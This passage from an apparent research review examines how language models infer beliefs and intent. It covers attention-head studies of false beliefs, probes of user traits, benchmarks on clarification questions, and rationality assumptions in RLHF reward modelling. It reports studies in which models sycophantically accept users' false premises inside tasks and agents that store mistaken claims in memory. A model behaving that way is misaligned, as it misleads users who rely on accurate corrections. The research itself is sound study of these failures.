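Sahin and colleagues asked whether the mechanism language models use to answer false-belief questions has anything to do with minds. They wrote a version of the taco story without Alice, in which a photographer takes a picture of the truck before the owner moves it, and the model must say where the photograph shows the truck. They also wrote a version in Python. If a program copies a list and then changes the original, the copy keeps the old values, but if it only gives the list a second name, both names show the change.

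In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the researchers replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on a matching prompt and measured how much the answer changed. Two groups stood out. One responded to whether a belief, photograph or copy no longer matched the current state of things, and a later group retrieved the answer. Largely the same heads mattered in all three versions. The effects of individual heads in the belief stories correlated at 0.76 with their effects in the photograph stories and at 0.87 with their effects in the code.

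The next experiment tested whether a signal taken from one kind of prompt would work in another. The researchers calculated how the activity of 22 divergence heads differed between out-of-date and up-to-date photographs, then added that difference while the model processed the text about Alice. This shifted the log odds towards the other street by 23.2 more than a random change of the same size did. A signal taken from belief stories shifted them by 20.9, and one from code by 15.6. Reversing the signal reversed the effect. Transfer was weaker in other directions. On the code prompts, for example, the belief signal had only 36% of the effect of the code signal.

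A further intervention suggested that the signal directs the retrieval heads to the name of the old street. Removing it from stories in which Alice had missed the move shifted the heads' attention from the old street's name to the new street's. Adding it to stories in which she had seen the move shifted their attention to the old street's name.

People seem to process false beliefs differently from language models. Brain-imaging studies have found that a region called the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs, although some researchers question the comparison. Sahin and colleagues found no comparable mechanism specific to beliefs, but they caution that one may exist elsewhere in the model. They also tested only two post-trained models, using simple stories, and did not test whether the heads form during pretraining.

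### Does a general detector count as a model of other minds?

The argument against is that a photograph has no mind, so if a component treats Alice and a photograph alike, its activity is not evidence that the model represents Alice as someone with goals, attention and habits. A model could pass every false-belief task by tracking which records are out of date, without modelling anyone's psychology.

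The argument for counting a shared mechanism as a model of beliefs is that a false belief and an old photograph both preserve an earlier state of the world, so it would be efficient for a network to learn this once and reuse it. A model of people also doesn't need parts that do nothing else. A hand-written Bayesian program for inferring goals stores beliefs in ordinary variables, and nobody concludes from this that it doesn't model beliefs. The relevant test for inferring intent is whether the network's answers change correctly with what a person has seen.

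By that standard, the argument for counting the detector as part of a model of what people know is stronger than the argument against, so it counts as one, though not as a model of how people err. A photograph can be out of date, but it cannot be tempted, hurried or bad at arithmetic, so the features Alice shares with it leave out most of the ways her choices could mislead an observer.

An experiment using the story of the late arrival could separate the two. Alice's information about the truck, the errands and the closing time is correct. The divergence heads might still help a model report that she expected to arrive by one o'clock, but something else would have to predict that she would get the sum wrong. If a model passed that test, researchers could disable the divergence heads and then look for whatever makes its answer depend on the difficulty of the plan.

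## How models represent users and read flawed requests

A model that allows for people's mistakes might internally represent the user, including the mistakes that user tends to make. Researchers have looked for such representations inside language models, mostly of traits such as age and income.

### Reading a user's traits from activations

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied the open 13-billion-parameter model Llama-2-Chat. They had no suitable conversations labelled with the user's traits, so they used GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to generate 13,900 conversations between an assistant and a user with a given trait. Probes trained on Llama-2-Chat's activations could then identify the user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status in new conversations with 94% to 98% accuracy.

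The researchers also steered the model's activations towards particular user traits and asked 30 questions per trait. GPT-4 matched the answers to the intended kind of user 93% to 100% of the time. In one case, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers steered it towards a user of low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

With 19 real users, the probes were right about age, gender and education 78% of the time after six turns of conversation. Always guessing "adult woman with a college education" would have done better, with at least 82% right, because every participant had a university degree, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women.

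In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested how much of the probes' accuracy on the written conversations could be explained by wording alone. Garg trained a simple classifier on counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters, without using a language model. The table compares its accuracy with that of probes that read activations either after a prompt about the user's trait or at the end of the user's message.

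| Trait | Probe after a prompt about the trait | Probe after the user's message | Wording alone | Wording alone, trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama-2-Chat's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 98% | 88% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 92% | 76% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 97% | no data |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 96% | 90% |

A model computes its activations from the text, so they contain information about the words in it. If a role-played child keeps mentioning homework, a probe can use the information about that word to identify the speaker as a child, even if the model has inferred nothing about the speaker. The probes' high accuracy therefore does not show that the model represents its user.

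It does not show the opposite either. Wording alone leaves room for an improvement of only 2 to 8 percentage points, so a model with a detailed picture of its users would score about the same as one without. As Garg notes, the writers of these conversations were supposed to make the trait visible, and a proper test needs conversations in which the wording does not reveal it.

Garg's reanalysis of a different study gives an example of stronger evidence. Probes trained to detect whether statements comparing numbers are true reached 97% accuracy on statements about Spanish translations. The wording classifier scored 49% on the translation statements, no better than chance, because the words that help with numbers don't help with translations.

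The steering results are harder to explain by differences in wording, since the text stayed the same. They show that these directions in the activations affect the answers, but a direction representing cheap travel as a topic could change an answer about flights as much as one representing a poor user.

### Writing a user back into the model

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, start with a model's own conclusions about a user. After a conversation $c$, they ask the model multiple-choice questions about a trait $a$, such as income, and record the probabilities $b_a(c)$ it gives to the answers. They also take the model's activations $h$ at one layer, a list of 4,096 numbers, and compress them to 128 numbers with a matrix $A$.

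A second copy of the model receives the question but not the conversation. A matrix $B$ adds the 128 numbers to this copy's activations $h'$:

$$v = A\,h, \qquad \tilde{h}' = h' + B\,v$$

An algorithm adjusts $A$ and $B$, but not the model, to minimise the gap between the copy's answers $\hat{b}_a(c)$ and the original ones:

$$\min_{A,B}\; \mathbb{E}_{c,a}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(b_a(c)\,\|\,\hat{b}_a(c)\big)\right]$$

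The copy never receives the conversation, so any information it has about this particular user must come from the 128 numbers. Unlike an ordinary probe, the method therefore shows that the model can use that information. However, the numbers could summarize the conversation's subject, and the copy could infer the trait again from that summary.

To steer the model on gender, for example, the researchers average the 128 numbers over users it takes to be men, do the same for women, and inject the difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, this method changed the model's answer to the multiple-choice question 78% of the time, compared with 21% for the same procedure on the ordinary activations and 13% for a random direction of equal size. The advantage over ordinary steering was smaller in OLMo-3-7B (23 percentage points) and Qwen3-8B (13 points).

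When the researchers steered one trait in Llama-3.1-8B, 37% of the answers about the other twelve traits changed too. The method therefore rarely changes just one belief about the user, although some of these changes are reasonable because education and income tend to go together. The comparison also favours the new method, because its training used the same kind of multiple-choice question as the test. But injected traits did affect open-ended writing, such as a story's protagonist, and changing the intent that the model attributed to the user affected how often it refused harmful requests.

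The same study supports Garg's worry about artificial text. Probes trained on prompts in which the user states or hints at a trait scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on similar prompts, but between 0.39 and 0.43 on natural conversations.

### Does any of these traits concern how people err?

Holmov and colleagues covered 13 traits, none of which describes how the user makes mistakes. "Error tolerance" refers to how well the user puts up with the AI's errors. The two closest traits are how sophisticated the user's reasoning is and whether the user wants the truth or confirmation of an existing view. Someone who seeks confirmation is likely to err in a predictable direction, but the probe measures what the model infers the user wants, not whether it predicts that the user will misjudge evidence.

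Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMI*, came closer by studying how much a model relies on its user's claims. They built 2,000 conversations, each with two helpful replies that complete the same request. One reply takes the user's word for something, and the other doesn't depend on it. The reasons to doubt the user included their competence, intentions and principles. Steering six post-trained models made their replies more or less trusting, as intended.

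Like the rationality parameter β, trust of this kind can represent that a user is unreliable, but not in which direction the user errs. The training data also mix honest incompetence with bad intentions, but only incompetence is relevant to inferring what a well-meaning person wants.

The preselected-flight example suggests a more direct experiment. In each conversation, a user describes four past trips. The site preselected the cheap flight twice and the expensive one twice, and the user booked each kind twice. Users in one group, the default-takers, accepted the preselected flight on all four trips, while the others accepted it on only two. Counts of words and word pairs are the same for both groups, so a wording classifier like Garg's should do no better than guessing. A probe that could tell the groups apart would have found something the model computed by comparing each booking with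 the preselected flight.

Researchers would then test the probe on users who accept or reject preselected insurance or software settings, which involve different vocabulary. Finally, they would steer the model towards "takes defaults" while it reads about a new traveller who booked a preselected expensive flight. With the numbers used earlier, the probability that this traveller wants to save money is 0.10 if they deliberate and 0.50 if they take defaults. Steering should move the model's answer towards 0.50, but leave it at 0.10 for a traveller who booked by phone and never saw the default.

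The user-trait studies above all used post-trained models, so researchers should also run this experiment on a pretrained one.

### False claims inside a task

Flawed requests provide a behavioral test of the same ability. People often base requests on false assumptions, and a helpful assistant has to notice this and work out what they would want if they knew. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 300 false claims, presenting each once as a bare question and once as part of a task.

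In one example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3.2 for the main features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008, and the model replied that the car reached customers in 2012. When they added that the user was writing a literature review and wanted formal prose in LaTeX, with nothing beyond what the request outlined, the model wrote a passage about the car's debut in 2008.

The researchers tried up to ten task versions of each claim and counted a correction as suppressed if the model fully accepted the claim in any version. A separate experiment used a single task version. The table shows the results of both experiments for five of the models.

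| Model | Corrects the bare question | Fully accepts the claim in a single task version | Fully accepts at least one of up to ten versions, if it corrected the bare question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96% | 30% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94% | 60% | 84% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 58% | 83% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92% | 50% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 4% | 31% |

The third column is closer to what one user would experience. It still shows a large effect compared with bare questions, where no model in the table fully accepted more than 5% of the claims.

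Much of the effect came from phrases that discourage comment. With a limit of 50 words and no such phrase, Gemini 3 Flash fully accepted 17% of the claims. When the prompt also gave some background and told the model not to bother verifying the basics, it fully accepted 84%. Someone who says this while writing a thesis is literally asking for no corrections, but almost certainly believes that the basics are right and would want to know about a wrong date. A model that reads the phrase as a considered preference treats a user with a false belief as fully informed.

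The researchers argue that the models detect the error but fail to act on it. In Qwen3.5-9B, the false words were about equally surprising to the model in both versions, with a correlation of 0.96. This is weak evidence, because identical words can be equally surprising whether or not a model recognises them as false. A steering experiment is more convincing. The researchers computed the difference in activations between corrections and compliant answers, then added it to the model's activations on 134 requests where the model had not corrected the error. With this change, the model corrected 58% of them. The gap between detecting an error and correcting it resembles the gap in theory-of-mind tests between recognising what a character knows and using that to predict what the character will do.

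Some models accept false premises even without a task. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that a language model built to run on users' devices invented answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises, at least 42 percentage points more than comparable small models did. It refused only 0.7% of ordinary questions, so the failure was specific to questions it should not have answered as asked.

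Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, may also lead a model to let an error stand. The damage can last in personal agents that keep notes between conversations. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested MiniMax-M3 in two such agents, which saved users' claims to their notes 23% and 24% of the time. Later tasks failed 35% and 37% of the time, compared with 30% and 33% when the claim stayed within the session. When users retracted a claim in conversation, failures in the same subject fell by less than three percentage points. Editing the notes worked better. An agent that infers intent from its notes can therefore treat a user's one-time mistake as a lasting fact about them.

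### Slips

Someone who makes a slip, such as typing the wrong date, knows the right answer. The best available figures on how models handle such errors come from *Knowing but Not Correcting*, where Qwen3.5-9B fully accepted 54% of wrong dates and 35% of wrong identities in at least one task version. But these errors were about public facts, such as the release date of GPT-4, which the model could check against what it had learned. It can't check a user's own flight number that way, so it has to detect a slip from context.

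*Context2Agent Bench* (2026) includes simulated customers who give a wrong date, flight number or amount in one message and correct it in the next. This tests whether an agent can update when told of a mistake. Spotting the mistake without help is harder. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) describes agents that accept a user's inaccurate report about a device when they could have run a diagnostic tool. It also describes users who don't correct an agent's wrong first interpretation, which the agent then acts on.

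A small test could show whether a model uses knowledge of how people mistype. Suppose a user flies out on 10 June, has a hotel until 16 June, and asks for a flight home on "6 June". That date is impossible, but the user could easily have dropped a "1", so the model should suggest 16 June. "3 June" would be just as impossible, but adding one digit wouldn't turn it into 16 June. A model that accounts for typing mistakes would be more likely to suggest the 16th in the first case and to ask in the second, while a model that only detects contradictions would treat both requests alike.

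### Steps that defeat the goal

In another kind of flawed request, the user considers a step that cannot achieve what they want. The standard example has become a question that spread online in early 2026, in which the user wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

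*The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested seven models on whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, using six phrasings. All except GPT-OSS-120B preferred walking every time. The researchers then varied the distance and compared the results with those for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense. A model that accounted for the need to have the car at the car wash would favour driving at any distance. Instead, all seven models became more inclined to drive as the distance grew, in much the same pattern as for the coffee shop. Mentioning the car wash made driving somewhat more likely at every distance, so the goal had some influence, but it did not override distance as it should have.

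The failure depends on the prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, a 2026 follow-up study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials when the system prompt contained only a reasoning template called STAR. When the same template was inside two longer prompts, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other. It could evidently connect the step to the goal, but often did not. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes such errors to salience bias, in which an explicit number draws attention away from an unstated requirement.

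The user in this example is asking a question and hasn't made a mistake, so the example tests only part of recognising a bad plan. A model that overlooks the missing car when answering the question will also overlook it when a user says they are about to walk to the car wash. If the model notices the problem, it still has to infer whether the user has forgotten the car or has a reason to go without it, such as asking about prices. The question is also well known by now, so a newer model may answer correctly because the question was in its training data.

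### Instructions with something missing

People leave things out of requests because they are in a hurry, do not know that a detail matters, or assume that it is obvious. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) measured how agents respond to such requests. It used 48 computer tasks in which the goal, the context or the constraints, such as which files the agent may open, had been removed or made vague. It tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in each of four harnesses (the software that gives a model its context and runs its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs.

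The table gives the results for complete and incomplete instructions. A run succeeds if the agent finishes the task and obeys the original constraints. Agents got no reply to their questions, so the last column is the researchers' estimate of the success rate if each agent that asked had then done as well as it did with complete instructions.

| Instructions | Finishes the task | Obeys the constraints | Succeeds | Estimated success with answers to its questions |
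|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Across the six kinds of incomplete instructions, agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with three of the harnesses and in 26.6% with the fourth. The harness affected the rate more than the model did, so a low rate is partly due to the software around the model.

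Asking helped most when the agent could tell that something was missing. Without a goal, an agent has nothing to complete, and the estimated gain of 24 percentage points implies that agents asked in at least 24% of those runs. When the constraints were missing, agents could finish the task and had little reason to stop and ask. The 0% success rate is harsh, because agents were scored on rules that nobody had told them, but it shows what can go wrong when a user forgets to mention a restriction and the agent assumes there is none.

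*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) kept 74 web tasks fixed and varied who asked for them. GPT-5.6 Terra played 44 users, from experts to retired people, and rewrote the tasks in those users' words. The agent saw only the rewritten request and could ask up to five questions. Across nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, average completion fell from 69% with the original instructions to 44% with the rewritten ones. Completion was lowest, at 40%, for requests from older users.

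Agents usually lost points despite following the user's instructions. In 60% of the cases that lost points, the agent acted on what the user had asked for but still got a requirement wrong. In another 11%, the agent stopped because the user had told it to, and the automatic checker counted this as a failure. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions concerned a requirement that the user had left out. Giving GPT-6 Astra the user's profile, or requiring it to ask a question, was not enough to make up the loss. A language model wrote these requests to imitate people such as a retired person or an expert, so they may not contain the omissions that real people make.

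Current models can ask useful questions when told to. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) gave agents 100 software projects based on real freelance jobs and instructed them to clarify the client's requirements before writing code. GPT-5.6 Luna's software passed all the tests in 6% of projects when it couldn't ask questions, 49% after it questioned a simulated client, and 75% when it had complete requirements from the start. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models after asking questions, at 67%.

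The difficulty therefore lies partly in deciding when to ask. An assistant should ask when the expected cost of a wrong guess exceeds the cost of the question. If $p$ is the probability of its best interpretation, $L$ the loss if that interpretation is wrong, and $k$ the cost of interrupting the user, it should ask when

$$(1 - p)\,L > k$$

Suppose an assistant is 90% sure which flight a traveller means, and being interrupted is as bad for the traveller as losing $5. If changing a wrong booking costs $300, the expected loss from guessing is $30, so the assistant should ask. If changing it costs $20, the expected loss is $2, so the assistant should go ahead. A low rate of questions can come from overconfidence, from underestimating the harm of a mistake, or from an exaggerated reluctance to interrupt. Only overconfidence is a fault in how the model infers intent, and researchers cannot identify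 it from the rate alone. They would also need the probabilities that the model gives to the possible interpretations.

### What developers teach assistants about intent

Developers train assistants to handle flawed requests. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. If a request conflicts with established facts or the user's broader aim, the model should point out the conflict and let the user decide. The spec also warns against sycophancy and uses a forgotten "not" as an example of a slip with serious consequences.

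Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which the company uses in training, distinguishes a person's request from the goal behind it and from standards the person would not think to mention. A user who asks for a word meaning "happy" may want several to choose from, so a single word would be too literal an answer. Someone who wants one bug fixed presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices but need not fix them. Both companies also want their models to respect people's right to make their own decisions.

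Training can greatly change this behaviour. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to ask for clarification when it is worthwhile. The agent asked before answering 86% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether a question was necessary in 84% of all cases, including those with complete instructions.

Pretraining may therefore contribute little when a finished assistant corrects a date or asks a sensible question. Failures to do so also do not show that pretraining taught the model nothing about human error, because post-training also rewards following instructions. This may be why the same model corrects an error in a standalone question but accepts it inside a task.

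Pretrained models would give clearer evidence, but they continue text and do not reliably answer requests, so the test has to look like an ordinary document. Researchers could base it on the exchange about the last three letters of a filename. They would give a pretrained model the opening question of a similar new thread and measure the probability it assigns to a reply asking whether the person wants the file extension. In a control thread, the person would explain that every filename ends in a three-letter country code. If the reply is much more probable in the first thread than in the control, the model has learned from text alone when a question is likely to differ from the goal behind it. Repeating the test after each stage of post-training would show what the developers' guidance adds.

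## Learning preferences without a stated model of rationality

Anyone who trains an assistant on people's judgments must assume something about how those judgments relate to what people want. Most developers use one short formula, which treats every mistake as random noise. A language model contains far more information than this formula about how people make mistakes, and researchers have tried several ways to use it.

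### The formula inside standard RLHF

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual way to turn raters' comparisons into rewards, the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score $r$. The probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

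Boltzmann-rational choice between the same two answers gives $\sigma(\beta(r_1 - r_2))$. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use this expression for comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model is therefore Boltzmann-rational choice with β fixed at 1. The standard training loss, which *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives as $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, contains no β at all. (Many RLHF papers do use the letter β, but for a penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point.)

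Setting β to 1 only fixes the scale of the rewards, but using a single β for every rater and every question is a substantial assumption. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the formula as a model of noise, in which each answer has a hidden reward and random errors from a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel disturb the comparison. The formula has no term for an error that most raters make in the same direction.

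In Tversky and Kahneman's Linda problem, people read that Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. If three in four raters prefer an answer with this mistake, the formula fits best when that answer's reward is higher by log 3, or about 1.1. Adding raters makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce the answer with the higher reward, so an error that 75% of raters make can become one that the assistant makes nearly every time.

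Jeon and colleagues show that the formula also fits other kinds of feedback. For example, a person who switches off a robot has chosen "off" over letting it carry on. In each case, the designer must list the options the person was choosing between. They warn that a wrong list can spoil the inference, as it would if the list included the third flight but the traveller never scrolled down to it.

### Letting a judge set β

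In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues keep the formula but give each comparison its own β. A language model acts as a judge. It reads the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability $D$ that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. Then

$$\beta = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big), \qquad \text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

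The threshold θ is the value of $D$ at which β is one half, and $k$ sets how sharply β falls around it. With $k = 10$ and $\theta = 0.5$, a comparison with $D = 0.2$ has a β of 0.95 and one with $D = 0.8$ has a β of 0.05. The main experiment used a steeper curve, with $k = 30$ and $\theta = 0.4$, so β dropped almost abruptly from near 1 to near 0 around the threshold.

The loss multiplies the reward gap by β inside the logistic function. At the start of training, when the two rewards are about equal, a comparison with a β of 0.95 pushes them apart about 20 times as hard as one with a β of 0.05. In the Linda example, giving the three mistaken comparisons a β of 0.05 and the sound one a β of 0.95 changes the best-fitting gap from 1.1 in favour of the mistaken answer to about 2.5 in favour of the sound answer.

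Horter and colleagues tested this on CogBias, a collection of multiple-choice questions designed to trigger 29 biases. They reduced each question to its least biased and most biased options, then simulated raters who usually preferred the more biased one. They fitted a reward model to the raters' choices and used it to train Mistral-7B, a small open language model. The table gives the share of test questions on which the trained model chose the less biased option. Before this training, Mistral-7B chose that option 42.4% of the time.

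| Biased labels for each sound label | β fixed at 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 did not help either, as one would expect if a constant β only rescales the rewards.

A further test, on a smaller set of 205 questions, compared two ways of setting β. Accuracy was 9.4% when β depended only on whether a question was likely to trigger a bias, and 54.6% when it depended on whether the chosen answer was biased. The judge has to recognise which answer is biased because the first method gives every label on a question the same β, so the biased answer still prevails when most labels are biased.

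The trained model tended to improve more on biases where the judge was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.84 between the judge's accuracy and the improvement. It improved by over 80 percentage points on the 21 biases where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point on the four where the judge was right less than 55% of the time.

No human rater took part, and every question had an option that the researchers could treat as correct. They used these answers to choose $k$ and θ. They also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge's verdicts were systematically backwards, and flipped those verdicts. Real comparisons often have no correct answer to calibrate against, for example when a rater chooses between two sympathetic replies to a grieving user.

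A low β also reduces the influence of a biased answer but can't reverse it, because the formula keeps β above zero. Each biased label still pushes the reward model slightly towards the mistake. If all four raters get the Linda problem wrong, the reward model will learn to prefer the wrong answer, however sure the judge is that they were misled.

The assumption about rationality is now encoded in the judge's weights and prompt, and in $k$ and θ. Developers can inspect part of it by reading the comparisons with the lowest β and by measuring the judge's accuracy on each known bias, but they cannot tell from a score of 0.8 what the judge classified as the error.

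### Accounting for the direction of an error

The formula can reverse a biased judgment only if it has a separate term for any pull towards an option that doesn't depend on its value. Suppose the probability of choosing answer 1 is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2 + b)$, and raters have a known bias towards it of $b = 2$. A three-to-one majority for answer 1 then implies that $r_1 - r_2 = 1.1 - 2 = -0.9$, so answer 2 is better even though most raters chose answer 1.

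Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, use a term like this for people who review an assistant's proposals. A programmer may turn down a good rewrite of their code because checking it would take all afternoon. In the paper's model, the probability that the user accepts is

$$P(\text{accept}) = \sigma\big(\kappa\,[\Delta V - \rho\, g(d)]\big)$$

Here $\Delta V$ is how much the user would gain from the proposal, $d$ is how far the proposal departs from the current version, and $g$ converts that distance into difficulty of checking. ρ is the user's sensitivity to this difficulty, and κ serves as the rationality parameter.

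Suppose a rewrite is equally likely to be worth +2 or −2 to the user, κ is 1, and the penalty for checking is 2.7. The user will reject the rewrite with probability 0.67 if it is worth +2 and 0.99 if it is worth −2. A rejection should therefore lower the probability that the rewrite was good from 0.50 to 0.40. An assistant that ignores the penalty for checking would lower it to 0.12 and might never suggest anything similar.

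Zhu and colleagues tested a planner that uses this model on simulated users who move through a small network of possible designs. When designs were hard to check, the planner reached the user's preferred design in 51.5% of runs. A version that also learned the user's preferences and sensitivity to difficulty, but chose each proposal only for its immediate benefit, reached it in 21.5%. One that always proposed the most valuable design, however hard it was to check, never reached it. When checking was easier, looking ahead gave no advantage.

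They also prove that, under fairly general conditions, the proposals that reveal the most about a user's sensitivity to difficulty are ones the user will probably reject. An assistant that only tries to get its suggestions accepted will therefore be slow to learn why people reject them.

The simulated users followed the planner's own response model, so the results do not show that real users behave this way. The planner can separate dislike from difficulty only because the researchers specified how difficulty grows with distance. They note that the right measure of difficulty probably depends on the task. A language model might be able to estimate how hard a particular change is to check, but the experiments did not include one.

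### Language models inside an explicit planner

A language model can also supply the parts of Bayes' rule that are hardest to write by hand. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) use a language model to list possible preferences and estimate how likely each action would be under each of them. An ordinary program then applies Bayes' rule.

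In one test, a simulated person walks away from an open Chinese restaurant until they can see that the Japanese restaurant is closed, then comes back to eat Chinese food. The natural conclusion is that they like Japanese food best and Chinese food second. Out of 20 hypotheses, the combined system gave this one a probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o gave it 1.2% when asked for the probabilities directly.

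Doing the arithmetic outside the language model mattered most for smaller models. In a second study with seven models and ten routes, the combined system's estimates correlated significantly with those of an exact Bayesian observer for every model. When the language models had to apply Bayes' rule themselves, only three produced estimates that correlated significantly with the observer's.

Another example comes closer to discounting misleading choices. Carol wants to book a restaurant for Alice's birthday and has seen Alice choose four meals. Alice made three of the choices because of what was available, where she was or because she was ill. The combined system gave a total probability of 37% to the two hypotheses that matched Alice's real tastes, Thai and Indian food. Asked directly, GPT-4o gave them 5%, and gave 62% to hypotheses about plain or comforting food. Alice was constrained rather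 than mistaken, but an observer who allows for mistakes has to discount choices in the same way.

This system represents its assumption about rationality as a table giving the probability of each action under each hypothesis. Anyone can print that table, which would contain only four numbers for the preselected flight.

| Chance of booking the expensive flight | Wants to save money | Wants to save time | Resulting probability of "save money" |
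|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive flight preselected | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Cheap flight preselected | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.15 |

A language model that ignored defaults would obviously be at fault, because it would put 0.10 and 0.90 in both rows. Researchers could also check the numbers against behaviour by paying some travellers to save money and others to save time, then counting their bookings on each version of the page. The payment determines which bookings count as mistakes, a normative assumption that researchers cannot get from behaviour alone.

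The list of hypotheses needs checking too. GPT-4o's list for the restaurants included a person who chooses at random, so such a list can contain behaviour types as well as tastes. But Bayes' rule can't assign any probability to an explanation that isn't on the list. If the list omits "accepts whatever is preselected", the system will attribute such a traveller's bookings to their tastes. Gelpí and colleagues warn that a language model may also propose biased or stereotyped hypotheses.

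*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) puts a similar system in a robot that builds a structure with a human partner. The robot knows only its own view of the target. For each view the partner might have, a language model predicts what the partner would do and compares this with what they did. The usual alternative, a Boltzmann model, may require solving a separate planning problem for every candidate goal. In a pilot study with five graduate students, the robot needed fewer steps than either a version without this inference or a robot trained by reinforcement learning. The study did not test a Boltzmann model, so it does not show whether the language model or a Boltzmann model predicts people better.

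In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues present LIRAS, a system in which Gemini 2.0 Flash reads a description of a scene and writes a program that specifies the possible goals, the available actions and what the person can see. A Bayesian planner then infers the person's goal. The researchers, rather than Gemini, wrote the rule for how people act, which assumes that everyone makes Boltzmann-rational choices with the same reliability.

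In a task about students choosing between food trucks, the system's estimates of what each student wanted correlated at 0.75 with people's estimates. Gemini alone reached 0.23, and OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, reached 0.45. When Gemini wrote the program but had to guess the answer without the planner, the correlation was 0.19. A language model can therefore be much better at describing a situation than at working out what follows from it.

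The assumption about rationality in LIRAS is a single visible line. An engineer could replace it with a planner that stops searching early or models temptation. The system currently uses the language model's knowledge of situations but none of its knowledge of human error. Its high scores measure agreement with human observers, who may themselves expect too much rationality, so they do not show that leaving out knowledge of human error is safe.

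### Stating preferences in words

Armstrong goes further, proposing to drop the formula and ask a language model directly what a person wants. The assumption about rationality is then implicit in the model's weights and the wording of the prompt. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) includes a prompt for inferring users' preferences from their past conversations. If a user has often chosen a certain value, the prompt instructs the model to "assume this is their preference".

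This is a rationality assumption in plain English, and a reader can easily see where it fails. A model following it would infer that a traveller who has accepted the same preselected flight ten times firmly prefers that flight. Adding "unless the site preselected it" would be easier than changing an equation, but developers would still have to test whether the model follows the new wording.

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) expresses preferences in words but keeps the formula. It starts from the problem that any two options differ in many ways, so a single choice has many possible explanations. If a student chooses Brown University over Penn State, people assume that the student prefers small classes, not universities that come early in the alphabet. Nothing in a standard reward model favours the first explanation. In the paper's experiments, the numerical description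 of each option has 4,096 entries, far too many to interpret from a few choices.

The researchers had a language model write reasons for choosing each of many options, then group the reasons into ten dimensions, such as emotional depth and humour for films. Each person made 20 choices. If $u_t$ lists how the chosen and rejected options in choice $t$ differ on the ten dimensions, the method finds the person's weights θ by minimising

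$$-\sum_{t} \log \sigma(\theta \cdot u_t) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta - \bar{\theta}\rVert^2$$

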